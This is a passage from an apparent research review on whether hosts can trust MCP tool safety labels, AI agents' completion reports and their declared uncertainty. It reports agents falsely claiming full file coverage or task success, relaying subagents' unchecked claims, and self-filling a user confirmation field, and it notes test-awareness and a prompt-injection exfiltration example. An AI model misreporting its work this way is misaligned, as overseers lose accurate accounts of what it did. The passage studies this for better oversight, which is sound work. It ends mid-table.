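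A tool description that overclaims often only wastes the agent's time, but it can also claim a safeguard that the tool lacks. According to its description, one tool for placing orders on the MAX exchange required the user to approve each order first, but its code submitted the order directly. A host that relied on this description could reasonably skip its own permission prompt, and the tool would then place the order without anyone asking the user.

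Undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8% of cases, or roughly 2.8% of the tools with usable descriptions. This category comes closest to a false read-only label but matches it only loosely, because it includes tools that use a lot of computing power or send data elsewhere without changing anything, and it leaves out some tools that Shi and colleagues counted under mismatched functions. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. A "closed-world" label on that tool would be false, though a read-only label could still be true.

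The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of the total but accounted for 60.3% of all cases. On servers with more than one inconsistent tool, about two thirds of the cases were of the server's most common kind. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat the same fault by reusing templates and habits. A reviewer who finds one misdescribed tool therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools.

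An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), looked at whole servers instead of single tools. It compared the code of 10,240 servers with their documentation and found substantial mismatches in about 13%. It looked only for functions that the documentation left out, not for overclaiming. One server, zerops-mcp, was documented as providing read-only access to GitHub, but its code contained an undocumented function for changing user information.

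### Missing and wrong labels

Two studies counted the hints directly. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own computers and tried to start each one once, without repairs. The 195 that worked had 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which carried no hints. Developers seem to decide on hints for a whole project rather than for each tool, since 72 servers had hints on every tool, 122 had none, and no server had hints on only some.

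In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) surveyed remote servers and found at least one hint on 74.0% of 98,291 tools. But a single publisher supplied 45.0% of all the tools and set all four hints on every one, apparently from a template, which is poor evidence that anyone considered each tool. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labelled destructive.

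Neither study checked whether the labels were true. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on that in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They sampled 1,000 server repositories and used a simple program to flag tools that might be destructive, for example because of a word like "delete" in the name. Language models then read the code of 366 of these tools and judged 269 to be destructive. After weighting, about 5.4% of the destructive tools were labeled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own.

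The figures also give a rough likelihood ratio for a "safe" label. Among flagged tools, about 17.4% of the harmless ones had such a label and did not ask the user, compared with 5.4% of the destructive ones, a ratio of about 3.2. If half the tools of this kind were destructive, about a quarter of those with a safe label would still be destructive.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Two people rechecked 60 of the models' judgements and disagreed about a few tools, all of which the models had called destructive and the people considered reversible or harmless, so some of the "false" labels may be correct. But the program missed most destructive tools, and including those raises the 5.4% to at least 10.6%. The ratio is also weak evidence about tools with names like "get" or "list", which the program mostly skipped.

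### What the app directories check

Some companies review labels before they list a server in their directories. Anthropic tells developers that missing labels are the most common problem and cause 30% of rejections. Its checklist also rules out any tool that mixes reading with writing, even if the description explains which operations are safe. Any fixed read-only label would be wrong for some calls to such a tool.

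OpenAI's written rules go further, requiring developers to set three of the hints accurately on every tool and justify each in writing. Its guidelines list incorrect or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. According to a rejection notice that a developer quotes in the forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, one or more labels did not appear to match the tool's behaviour. So the reviewers do check whether labels are accurate, as well as whether they are present.

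Even when a label is required, the developer chooses its value. The developer also writes any justification, although a specific explanation is easier to test than a bare "true". Anthropic scans every submission automatically and lists it by default as a "Community" connector. It promotes a smaller number to "Verified", and reviewers run each tool in those connectors. Running a tool would confirm a read-only label only if the reviewers also checked the server for changes afterwards. Tools run the same way under either listing, so a tool labelled read-only can skip the permission prompt after only the automatic scan.

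### Labels that tighten and labels that loosen

Unreliable labels can still be useful if the host limits their effect. Labeling a harmless tool as destructive only causes an unnecessary prompt, while labeling a destructive tool as read-only may cause the user to lose data without being asked. Developers also have little reason to call a harmless tool destructive, since the extra prompts would annoy their users, so a destructive label is fairly believable even from an unknown developer. This suggests that hosts should let unverified labels make permission checks stricter but require proof before a label can relax them.

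Under MCP's cautious defaults, a destructive label changes nothing. A host that follows those defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so labels can only make it less cautious. A destructive label helps only with hosts that let unlabelled tools run without approval, and there are many of these. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts and developer kits and found that 32 had no approval step by default. If those 32 prompted for tools labelled destructive, they would catch about a fifth of all destructive tools (95% confidence interval 6% to 44%), but none of them does. A destructive label made no difference in 39 of the 41. The clearest exception was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the labels to decide whether to prompt.

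Yao and colleagues also estimated the downsides of stricter rules by pairing the sampled tools with 25 applications. The last row of the table below follows from the rule's definition.

| Rule for the application | Destructive tools that run without approval | Harmless tools that lead to a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Relay any question the server asks | 56.7% | 35.2% |
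| Prompt unless the tool has a safe label | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Prompt before every call | 0% | 100% |

The third rule removes most of the danger, but it still lets anyone's label loosen the permission check, and the remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools labelled safe. The rule in the last row refuses all unverified labels. For the tools in this table, that raises the prompt rate on harmless tools by only 17.4 percentage points, compared with 50.1 for the move from current defaults to the third rule. Most of the extra prompts come from harmless tools that nobody has labelled.

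The burden would be greater for ordinary reading tools, which the table mostly leaves out. In Trofimov and Novikov's survey, at least 26% of tools were labelled read-only even with the dominant publisher excluded, and each of these would need a prompt until someone verified it. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, another forum thread, developers complain that ChatGPT had started asking for permission at every call to tools they had labelled read-only, which one calls "really tedious". People who see dozens of such prompts may start approving them without reading them, including the ones that matter. Yao and colleagues counted whether a person had to decide, but not whether that person read the question.

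Few servers ask the user for confirmation, as the second row shows, so leaving the question to the server would do little. Some servers instead require the call to include "confirm=true", which the model can fill in itself. In one set of tests, a model did so on its first attempt in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for confirmation and without consulting the user. The field therefore recorded a confirmation that the user had not given, though no harm followed because the user had requested the deletion in those runs.

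A host can skip many permission prompts without relying on the label if something else prevents the tool from writing. For example, a company could give its customer search tool a database login that cannot change records. The host could then skip the prompt because of the login, and an incorrect label would do no damage to the database. Restricting access this way takes work for each tool, but it is much easier where developers have separated reading from writing, as Anthropic's directory requires.

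Even a tool that provably changes nothing can contribute to harm. The protocol's maintainers give the example of an email search, whose risk depends on the other tools in the session. If the agent can also read web pages and send messages, a malicious page may cause it to find private emails and send them to a stranger. The search's read-only label would still be accurate, so the permission gate would have to stop the outgoing message.

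## AI agents that declare their own work complete

When an AI agent finishes a job, it usually writes a short report, and a person or another agent acts on it. A developer merges the code, a manager forwards the brief, or a second agent starts the next step. The agent is then the requester, and its "done" is a completeness flag. Nobody had a log of what the office worker who filled in the deletion form had done, but the software that runs an agent normally logs every tool call, so outsiders can compare the agent's report with what it did.

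In many systems the flag also decides whether the agent keeps working. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks end a run and found that 13 stop on a signal from the model. Some frameworks stop when the model's reply contains an agreed phrase or a call to a special "finish" tool. Others stop at the first reply with no tool call, even if that reply doesn't say the task is complete. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, records such a run as "finished", a status its code defines as having completed the task.

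### Comparing the report with the log

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that measures how often agents misreport the extent of their work. In each of its five tasks, the agent received a folder of files and a request for a one-page brief. The agents audited the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewed an infrastructure configuration (100), decided whether a payments service was ready for release (221), vetted a collection of mathematical proofs (240) and planned a software team's next few weeks from its backlog (519). The researchers broke no tools, withheld no files and asked the agents to say how they had scoped their reviews.

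The researchers tested eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line programs and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure what the agent read, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file of the task. They then searched the output of the agent's tool calls for those lines. A file counted as touched if at least one of its lines turned up, even in keyword search results. Reading by subagents, helpers that an agent can delegate work to, also counted.

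For each run in which the agent left a file untouched, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. It classified the report by whether the agent admitted leaving files untouched, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed to have read everything.

Agents touched every file in 366 runs. In the other 774, they admitted missing files 152 times, didn't mention it 213 times and claimed full coverage 409 times. The last column of the table shows what would get through a gate that passed every report that didn't admit missing files.

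| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Silent about a gap | Falsely claimed full coverage | Complete among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 54.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 19.6% |
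| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 50.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 36.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 47.8% |
| All models | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 37.0% |

Some of the false claims were very specific. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but told the user it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", although it had left 46 unopened. A true claim could also mislead. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had never looked inside 85 of them.

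The counts depend on the language model's reading of each report. When Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete run eight more times, it gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether an agent had claimed full coverage or said nothing about it, which doesn't affect the last column. But repeating the judgments can't rule out a mistake that the model makes every time.

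### What a gate gains from the claim

The gate in the table stops the 152 reports in which the agent admits a gap and passes the other 988. Nobody checked whether agents that had touched every file ever admitted gaps. If none did, 366 of the 988 reports that pass are complete, or 37.0%, compared with 32.1% without the gate. The likelihood ratio of a report with no admitted gap is then 774 ÷ 622, or about 1.2.

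The gate's benefit varies by model. Claude Opus 5 reported 25 of its 61 gaps, so the gate raises its share of complete reviews by 13 percentage points. GPT-5.6-luna reported 3 of 78, and its share rises by less than one point.

A stricter gate could require an explicit statement that the agent had read everything. This would raise the share of complete reviews among accepted reports to at most 47.2% (366 of 775), and only if every complete report included the statement. Some complete reports did not include it. In one security audit, for example, GPT-5.6-luna read every line but did not say so when it described its review. The estimate also assumes that agents that omitted the statement would still omit it if the form asked for it. If all 213 of those runs supplied it, the share would fall back to 37.0%.

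Most users care more about whether the agent found the problems than whether it opened every file. Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Those that didn't mention a gap in their coverage missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that opened every file. These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, so skipped files may not account for the whole difference. But reading clearly mattered, because agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the rest.

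Agents that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%. A gate that stops their reports therefore helps somewhat, but it lowers the overall share of missed defects only from 49.8% to 45.4%. It also delays the only incomplete reports that warned readers of a gap.

Training may create the same incentive. A grader that sees only the final report may score it higher for claiming completeness than for disclosing a gap. OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions. It trained a later model, GPT-5, partly on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench, counting silence as misleading. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused this.

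### When skipping files is sensible

A good reviewer does not always read everything. Someone planning two weeks of work can skip tickets that obviously belong to next year, and a security auditor may search hundreds of similar files for one dangerous pattern instead of opening each. On this view, some of the 774 incomplete runs were sensible.

Smyth and colleagues accept that selective reading can be legitimate, and the benchmark allows for it. A file counts as touched if a search returns even one line of it, and an agent loses no marks for reading only part of a touched file. An agent can also skip files if it says so. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read about 100 files in full and searched the remaining 120 or so for particular faults. The judge counted this as an admission, even though 54 files never appeared in the agent's tool output.

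The objection is strongest for the 213 silent runs. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra read all four files that contained defects and listed the areas it had covered, but did not mention 25 files it had not opened. A reader who expected a selective audit might not feel misled. Even if every silent run is acceptable, the 409 false claims remain, and they make up 52.8% of the incomplete runs. An agent that says it read 221 files when it read 175 has made a false statement, even if stopping there was sensible.

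The lenient standard also makes the reviews look more thorough than they were. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of all runs, and in 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. If "complete" meant reading every line, the gate would raise the share of complete reviews from 19.3% to about 22%.

These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. An agent asked to check five files would probably read them all. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by running them on Claude Opus.

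### Delegating the reading

Dividing the files among subagents is an obvious remedy. Smyth and colleagues tested it with three Claude models and three GPT models, in 600 runs that required subagents and 600 that forbade them. Delegation raised the share of runs that touched every file from 43.0% to 67.5% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%.

Delegating to subagents increased the share of complete reviews but made the completeness flag less useful. Agents misled the user or kept quiet in 183 of 195 incomplete runs (93.8%) with subagents, compared with 276 of 342 (80.7%) without them. The same gate would therefore raise the share of complete reviews from 43.0% to 48.3% without subagents, but only from 67.5% to 68.9% with them.

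One possible reason is that the main agent must rely on its subagents' declarations. In the system card reporting its tests of Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The completeness flag the user sees would then depend on a second flag that is also unchecked. The change was clearest in the Claude models, since the GPT models already misled or kept quiet in more than 90% of their incomplete runs.

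### Success claims on desktop tasks

Whether a review is complete depends on the standard, but software can check the results of many computer tasks. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, examines the computer afterwards, for example to check whether the agent saved a brightened copy of an image under the right name. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus on 361 of these tasks, and it fully solved 290 (80.3%). When the agent called "done", the software around it entered a stage called "verifying", which reported success without checking anything.

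The agent claimed success 331 times and was right 267 times, or 80.7%. Someone who assumed every task had succeeded would have been right 80.3% of the time. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a success claim, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

Ignorance does not explain every false report of completion. In one failed run, the agent wrote in its working notes that it should declare the task infeasible, then called "done". Phrases such as "not working" appeared in the notes of 59 of the 71 failed runs, but also in those of 131 of the 290 successful runs, so they did not always mean that the agent knew it had failed. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

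The same model did much better when it only had to judge whether a task was possible. It did this in a separate step, inspecting the computer before any work began, and rejected 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. All seven impossible tasks it let through ended with a false claim of success.

The length of a run was also more informative than the agent's claim that it had finished. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those made after more than fifty steps. The surrounding software counts the steps, so a gate can use the number without asking the agent. Kumar and colleagues combined such signals in an external monitor that caught 42.3% of failures and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successes.

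A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, also attempted the same tasks. It solved about 31% of them and was right in 44.9% of its 214 success claims, so its claims were less reliable than the stronger agent's but more informative.

| Setting | Complete or successful overall | Among runs a gate would pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench, all models | 32.1% | 37.0% | 1.2 |
| OverclaimBench, subagents forbidden | 43.0% | 48.3% | 1.2 |
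| OverclaimBench, subagents required | 67.5% | 68.9% | 1.1 |
| OSWorld, stronger agent | 80.3% | 80.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld, weaker agent | 31.3% | 44.9% | 1.8 |

The weaker agent's success claims may have been more informative than the stronger agent's mainly because it often ran out of steps before it could make a false one. Kumar and colleagues instead attribute the difference to candour, because the weaker agent declared failure 142 times and the stronger one never did. But by their own counts, the weaker agent's 214 success claims and the 147 runs in which it reached the 100-step limit account for all 361 tasks, so many of the declared failures must be runs that the limit cut off.

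### Work reports in real projects

Researchers choose the tasks in a benchmark, so its error rates may not match those of everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 work reports from randomly selected real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim contradicted the records or lacked support in them.

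A report usually makes several claims, and the 162 would include an agent that finished the job but miscounted the files it had created, so that share is not the rate of false "done"s. To see what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from another set of conversations, in which a user had objected and the agent had conceded the point. In 235 of them the agent had overstated its success, and in 110 of those it had called something complete when a required part was missing. Users had noticed all of these errors, so the set probably underrepresents the kinds that users tend to miss.

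One agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change waiting for approval. It merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The tests and upload were real, but the code went to the wrong repository, so the pull request had not changed. A gate that checked the report against the test results would have passed it, and only checking the pull request itself would have revealed the problem.

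Sorting out a disputed claim, which happens only when somebody notices a problem, took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes.

A checker with access to the log can still miss unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the logs and asked it only to find unfaithful claims. It caught 59.7% of those the researchers had marked. When they told it which kinds of discrepancy to look for, it caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct.

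### System cards and newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to report this behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's June 2026 card for a test in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time and Claude Fable 5 4.6%. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the user or kept quiet in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The tests may differ in what the model has to notice. A failing test appears in the session, so the model only has to mention it, whereas an unopened file leaves no trace and the agent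 must compare the list of files with what it has read.

The companies' later statements are harder to apply to completion claims. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That count covers more than false reports, and a false claim of completion might not rank as higher-severity. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more willing to assert something false when its instructions asked it to. Tests run by the developer may also make a model look better than it is if the model recognises them. The critique *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts.

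Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that a completion claim can be informative. In simulated customer-service calls about phone and internet faults, they had the agent end each message with one of four progress tags, from "needs information" to "completed", and derived the right tag from the state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 11.5% of the time in between, when they mostly named a stage they had already passed.

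GPT-6 Astra made almost all its errors after the task was finished, when it too tended to name an earlier stage. It chose "completed" at 65 of 135 points where the task was finished and at no more than one of 956 points where it was not. That gives a likelihood ratio in the hundreds, far above any in the table. A gate that waited for this tag would almost never have passed unfinished work, but it would have held up about half of the finished work. Astra wrapped every tag in extra formatting, so the strict program that read the tags for the main analysis recognised none of them. These figures come from a second reading with the wrapping removed.

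This flag may have been better than the others for two reasons. A phone either meets the required connection speed or does not, whereas an agent reading 240 proofs can stop at any point. The flag also had no effect on what happened next, so the agent had no reason to choose the answer that would end the job.

The meaning of "completed" can also shift. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and told the agent that another system would handle the remaining step. The rate of false "completed" tags across nine models rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no nearer completion. The tag may have meant that the model's own part was over. A gate in a chain of agents would treat it as applying to the whole task and start the next step before the other system had done its share.

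## Agents and reviewers asked to declare their own doubts

An agent that reports on its work can also say which parts are guesses. A gate can use this uncertainty declaration to decide when to involve a person, letting work proceed if the agent declares no guesses and requiring a question if it does. For this to work, the agent has to notice that it is guessing, mark the guess, and then ask about it. In a recent engineering experiment, one agent marked every guess that turned out wrong but often failed to ask about the guesses it had marked.

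### Fifty design briefs

*From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studies topology optimization, a method for designing solid parts. An engineer describes the space available for the part, where the part is held, the forces on it, and how much of the space the material may fill. A program then works out where to put the material so that the part deforms as little as possible under the load. The program solves whatever problem it receives, so if the description is wrong, it can produce a part that is well optimized for the wrong job.

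The agent had to turn a short written brief into this description, called a specification. Of the 50 briefs, 40 stated everything the agent needed, and seven left out a fact that would change the design. For example, the brief for a pump bracket gave the dimensions and the pump's position and said "Design it for the pump", but didn't give the pump's weight. The other three briefs described impossible problems, such as an arm that swings freely on its hinge but has to hold up a load, and the right response was to refuse.

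Yang and Wang ran GPT-6.1-Sol under several sets of instructions. In one, the model was told not to ask questions but to choose a reasonable value wherever the brief didn't give one, and to state that it had done so. In another, it could ask about anything that was unclear and would change the design. In two others, it had to tag the source of every item in the specification as "stated", "derived" from numbers in the brief, or "assumed". One of these two allowed no questions. The other allowed questions only about items tagged "assumed", and the software rejected any others.

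A script containing the right answers stood in for the engineer. The agent offered two to four interpretations of the brief, and the script chose the one that matched its answers or, if none did, supplied the missing fact.

| Instructions | Right outcomes (of 50) | Wrong specifications delivered | Questions asked | Questions on fully stated briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 44 | 6 | none | none |
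| No questions, items tagged | 42 | 8 | none | none |
| Free questions | 50 | 0 | 59 | 45 |
| Questions only about items tagged "assumed" | 47 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

### What free questions fixed

Free questioning corrected all six misreadings without spoiling any correct outcomes. Five of the six involved briefs with a missing fact, where the instructions had required the agent to guess. The comparison therefore mostly shows the benefit of not forcing a guess. A simpler version of the agent, which had no tools but was allowed to refuse, delivered only one wrong specification. Its other 12 failures were refusals or malformed specifications.

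In the sixth misreading, the agent had a complete brief for a television bracket but added solid supports that nobody had requested. This was the only complete brief that the agent had got wrong without asking questions. Yet it asked 45 questions across 26 of the 40 complete briefs. Yang and Wang did not check whether each brief already contained the answer, so some of the 45 may have been reasonable. But an engineer who gets questions about most complete briefs may start answering without much thought, as users may do with frequent permission prompts.

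### Marked but not asked about

Limiting questions to tagged items reduced them from 59 to 6 and eliminated every question about fully stated briefs. It also lost three correct outcomes. Each time, the agent had tagged the faulty item "assumed" but didn't ask about it.

One was a camera mount that the brief said to make "as light as practical". The agent guessed how much material to allow and exceeded the intended amount by about a third. Another was a gearbox bracket whose brief did not say which direction was up, and the agent's interpretation left the part with almost nothing to carry the intended load. The third was the television bracket, to which the agent again added solid regions nobody had requested.

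The agent had declared the doubt correctly in all three cases, and a gate could have read the tag. But the instructions said only that the agent *may* ask about a tagged item. A stricter gate could hold back the specification until somebody had settled every assumption. Yang and Wang did not test this, but their counts suggest that it would have stopped 24 of the 47 specifications the agent delivered under this policy, the 3 wrong ones and 21 right ones. That count excludes tags on material constants, which the agent often applied after looking up the stiffness of a named alloy. If those counted too, the gate would have stopped 45 of the 47.

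An agent that asks no questions is in effect declaring the brief complete. When it could ask freely, the agent asked about all seven briefs that had a gap and stayed silent on 14 of the 40 complete ones. Under the limited policy, it stayed silent on all 40 complete briefs and on two of the seven with a gap, so it was 3.5 times as likely to stay silent on a complete brief as on one with a gap. Of the briefs it stayed silent on under that policy, 95% were complete (40 of 42), compared with 85% of all briefs (40 of 47).

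### How much the tags reveal

The run with tags but no questions is the best test of the tags, because no answers changed the result. All eight wrong specifications had an "assumed" tag on something the agent had got wrong, but 25 of the 39 right specifications also had an "assumed" tag, again ignoring material constants. A gate that passed only specifications without these tags would have passed 14 right ones and sent the other 33, including all eight wrong ones, to an engineer.

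Eight errors are too few to show that the tags would always work this well. An agent that left a quarter of its errors untagged on average would still have a 10% chance of tagging all eight.

The agent also expressed doubt in ordinary language. In the run without tags or questions, every closing message mentioned an assumption, so those messages could not be used to tell correct specifications from incorrect ones. The agent was more selective in the notes it wrote inside the specification. Yang and Wang also tried a check that does not rely on the agent's opinion. A program took each number that sets the position of a support, force, solid region or empty region, or the size of a force, and looked for it in the brief or tried to derive it by simple arithmetic.

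| The gate passes a specification if | Right ones passed | Wrong ones passed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closing message mentions no assumption | 0 of 41 | 0 of 6 | undefined, since nothing passes |
| The notes mention no assumption | 22 of 41 | 1 of 6 | 3.2 |
| No item except material constants is tagged "assumed" | 14 of 39 | 0 of 8 | no error passed |
| Every number can be traced to the brief | 40 of 41 | 3 of 6 | 2.0 |

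The third row comes from the tagged run and the others from the untagged one. The tracing program missed half of the errors, including some built from the brief's own numbers, such as a force in the wrong direction. But it would have sent an engineer only four specifications, three of them wrong. Across all the first runs with both models, it flagged 12 of 32 wrong specifications and 11 of 332 right ones. An engineer with little time might prefer a short list that is mostly errors, while one designing a safety-critical part might accept reviewing 33 specifications to catch all eight wrong ones. Yang and Wang devised the tracing check after the runs, so it needs a test on new briefs.

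### Errors that passed the fixed rules

Before a design could go ahead, 13 fixed rules checked the specification for faults such as a force applied to nothing, a part free to slide away, or a region marked both solid and empty. All six wrong specifications from the run without questions passed every rule. The rules had no access to the engineer's intention, so a valid bracket designed for the wrong pump could pass.

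Some of these errors would have mattered a great deal. One made the part deform about 164% more under the intended load, and the gearbox bracket had effectively no load path. Three others used 3% to 10% more material than the engineer wanted. This made the parts look slightly stiffer, so a reviewer who checked only stiffness would have preferred them to the correct designs.

Yang and Wang also planted faults in the 47 reference specifications that passed every rule. The rules caught 145 of 148 faults of the kinds they were written to detect, but only 21 of 226 faults that changed what the engineer had asked for. They caught none of the 47 specifications in which every force was reversed.

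### A second model that asked less

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently with the same tools and similar instructions. When free to ask, it asked only seven questions, none about a fully stated brief, and got 46 outcomes right. Two of its four errors came from guessing loads on incomplete briefs, which a question could have prevented. In the other two, it gave forces in kilonewtons but left the material's stiffness in units based on newtons, so the specification described a material 1,000 times too stiff. Claude did not ask about the units, and no rule checked whether the stiffness was plausible.

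Under the limited policy, Claude asked five questions and got 47 outcomes right. Like GPT-6.1-Sol, it had tagged the source of some errors as "assumed" without asking about them, and this accounted for two of its three errors. The third was another unit error, in a stiffness value that Claude tagged "stated" although the brief said only that the part was steel. This false tag also prevented any question about the value. Claude's "assumed" tags were more selective than GPT-6.1-Sol's, however. Excluding material constants, they appeared in 7 of its 44 correct specifications.

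The number of questions asked depends heavily on the model. The two models' accuracy with free questions did not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.12), so the results do not show which is better at the task. A company that sets up its gate around how often one model asks questions would need to measure that rate again before switching to another model.

### Who decided what was right

Wang and Yang judged the answers in their own study. Wang checked the briefs and reference specifications, but Claude Opus 5.5 had drafted them, which may have favoured it in the comparison. Wang also ruled on 41 disputed specifications from the original runs. Yang judged the same 41 without knowing which model or instructions had produced them, and the two agreed on 33. Under Yang's verdicts, the agent that could not ask questions got 45 outcomes right instead of 44, and the agent with free questions still got all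 50.

The runs with tags were less protected against bias, because Wang alone judged their disputed specifications and could see which instructions had applied. The loss of three outcomes under the limited policy could also be due to chance (p = 0.25). However, the logs show that in each of those three cases the agent tagged an item and did not ask about it.

The scripted engineer probably made questions look more useful than they would be in practice. It always knew the answer, never misunderstood a question, and could supply a fact that the agent had not offered as an option. A real engineer might not know the pump's weight, or might pick whichever reading looked familiar. Yang and Wang therefore treat the score of 50 out of 50 as an upper bound.

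### How models say they handle missing facts

Asking a model how it usually treats missing information would take much less effort than logging its work. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods. They gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and ran each task three times with a simulated user. Another model read the logs and classified the agent's behaviour on 23 points. On a small sample, its classifications matched those of the majority of three human annotators 83.5% of the time.

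Fourteen of the models also answered a questionnaire about their own behaviour. Song and colleagues put each question to each model ten times, shuffled the options, and asked the model to describe how it usually behaves rather than how it ideally should.

| Behaviour | Chosen in the questionnaire | Observed in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Continues on assumptions and flags them | 62.1% | 35.5% |
| Asks the user questions both before and after the first full answer | 91.4% | 15.9% |
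| Gives a conclusion and acknowledges its uncertainty | 100% | 31.3% |
| Admits its own mistake when correcting it | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Shows no check of its first result | 75.7% | 59.6% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. If a model flags its assumptions in 40% of tasks, more often than it does anything else, it would be correct to name flagging as its usual behaviour every time. Song and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model's most frequent answer matched its most frequent behaviour. The two matched on 50.9% of the points, compared with 33.3% for random answers.

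Even that match is weak evidence about the individual model, because on average a model's self-description matched the other models' most frequent behaviour 48.7% of the time, almost as often as it matched its own. Many of the answers may describe what a good assistant is supposed to do. But self-flattery can't explain all of them, since most of the answers in the table's last row were that the model showed no check.

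A company choosing a model for a gate that relies on flagged assumptions would therefore learn little from the model's description of itself. In the logs, however, the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, whereas Qwen's and Google's models often filled gaps without saying so. Those unstated assumptions matter most to such a gate because nothing in the answer would trigger a question.

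### Doubts that appear only after work begins

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for help when they cannot finish a task correctly without it. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Specialists planted three to five gaps in each task by removing a needed fact, making a requirement ambiguous, or adding a contradiction. One database task, for instance, required a count of "quick pit stops" but gave no time limit for "quick".

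The agent had a tool for asking a human, but a language model answered the questions. It compared each question with the list of planted gaps and returned the missing fact if the question addressed one. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". The researchers chose gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or by a lucky guess. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

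| Model | Database tasks solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Software tasks solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
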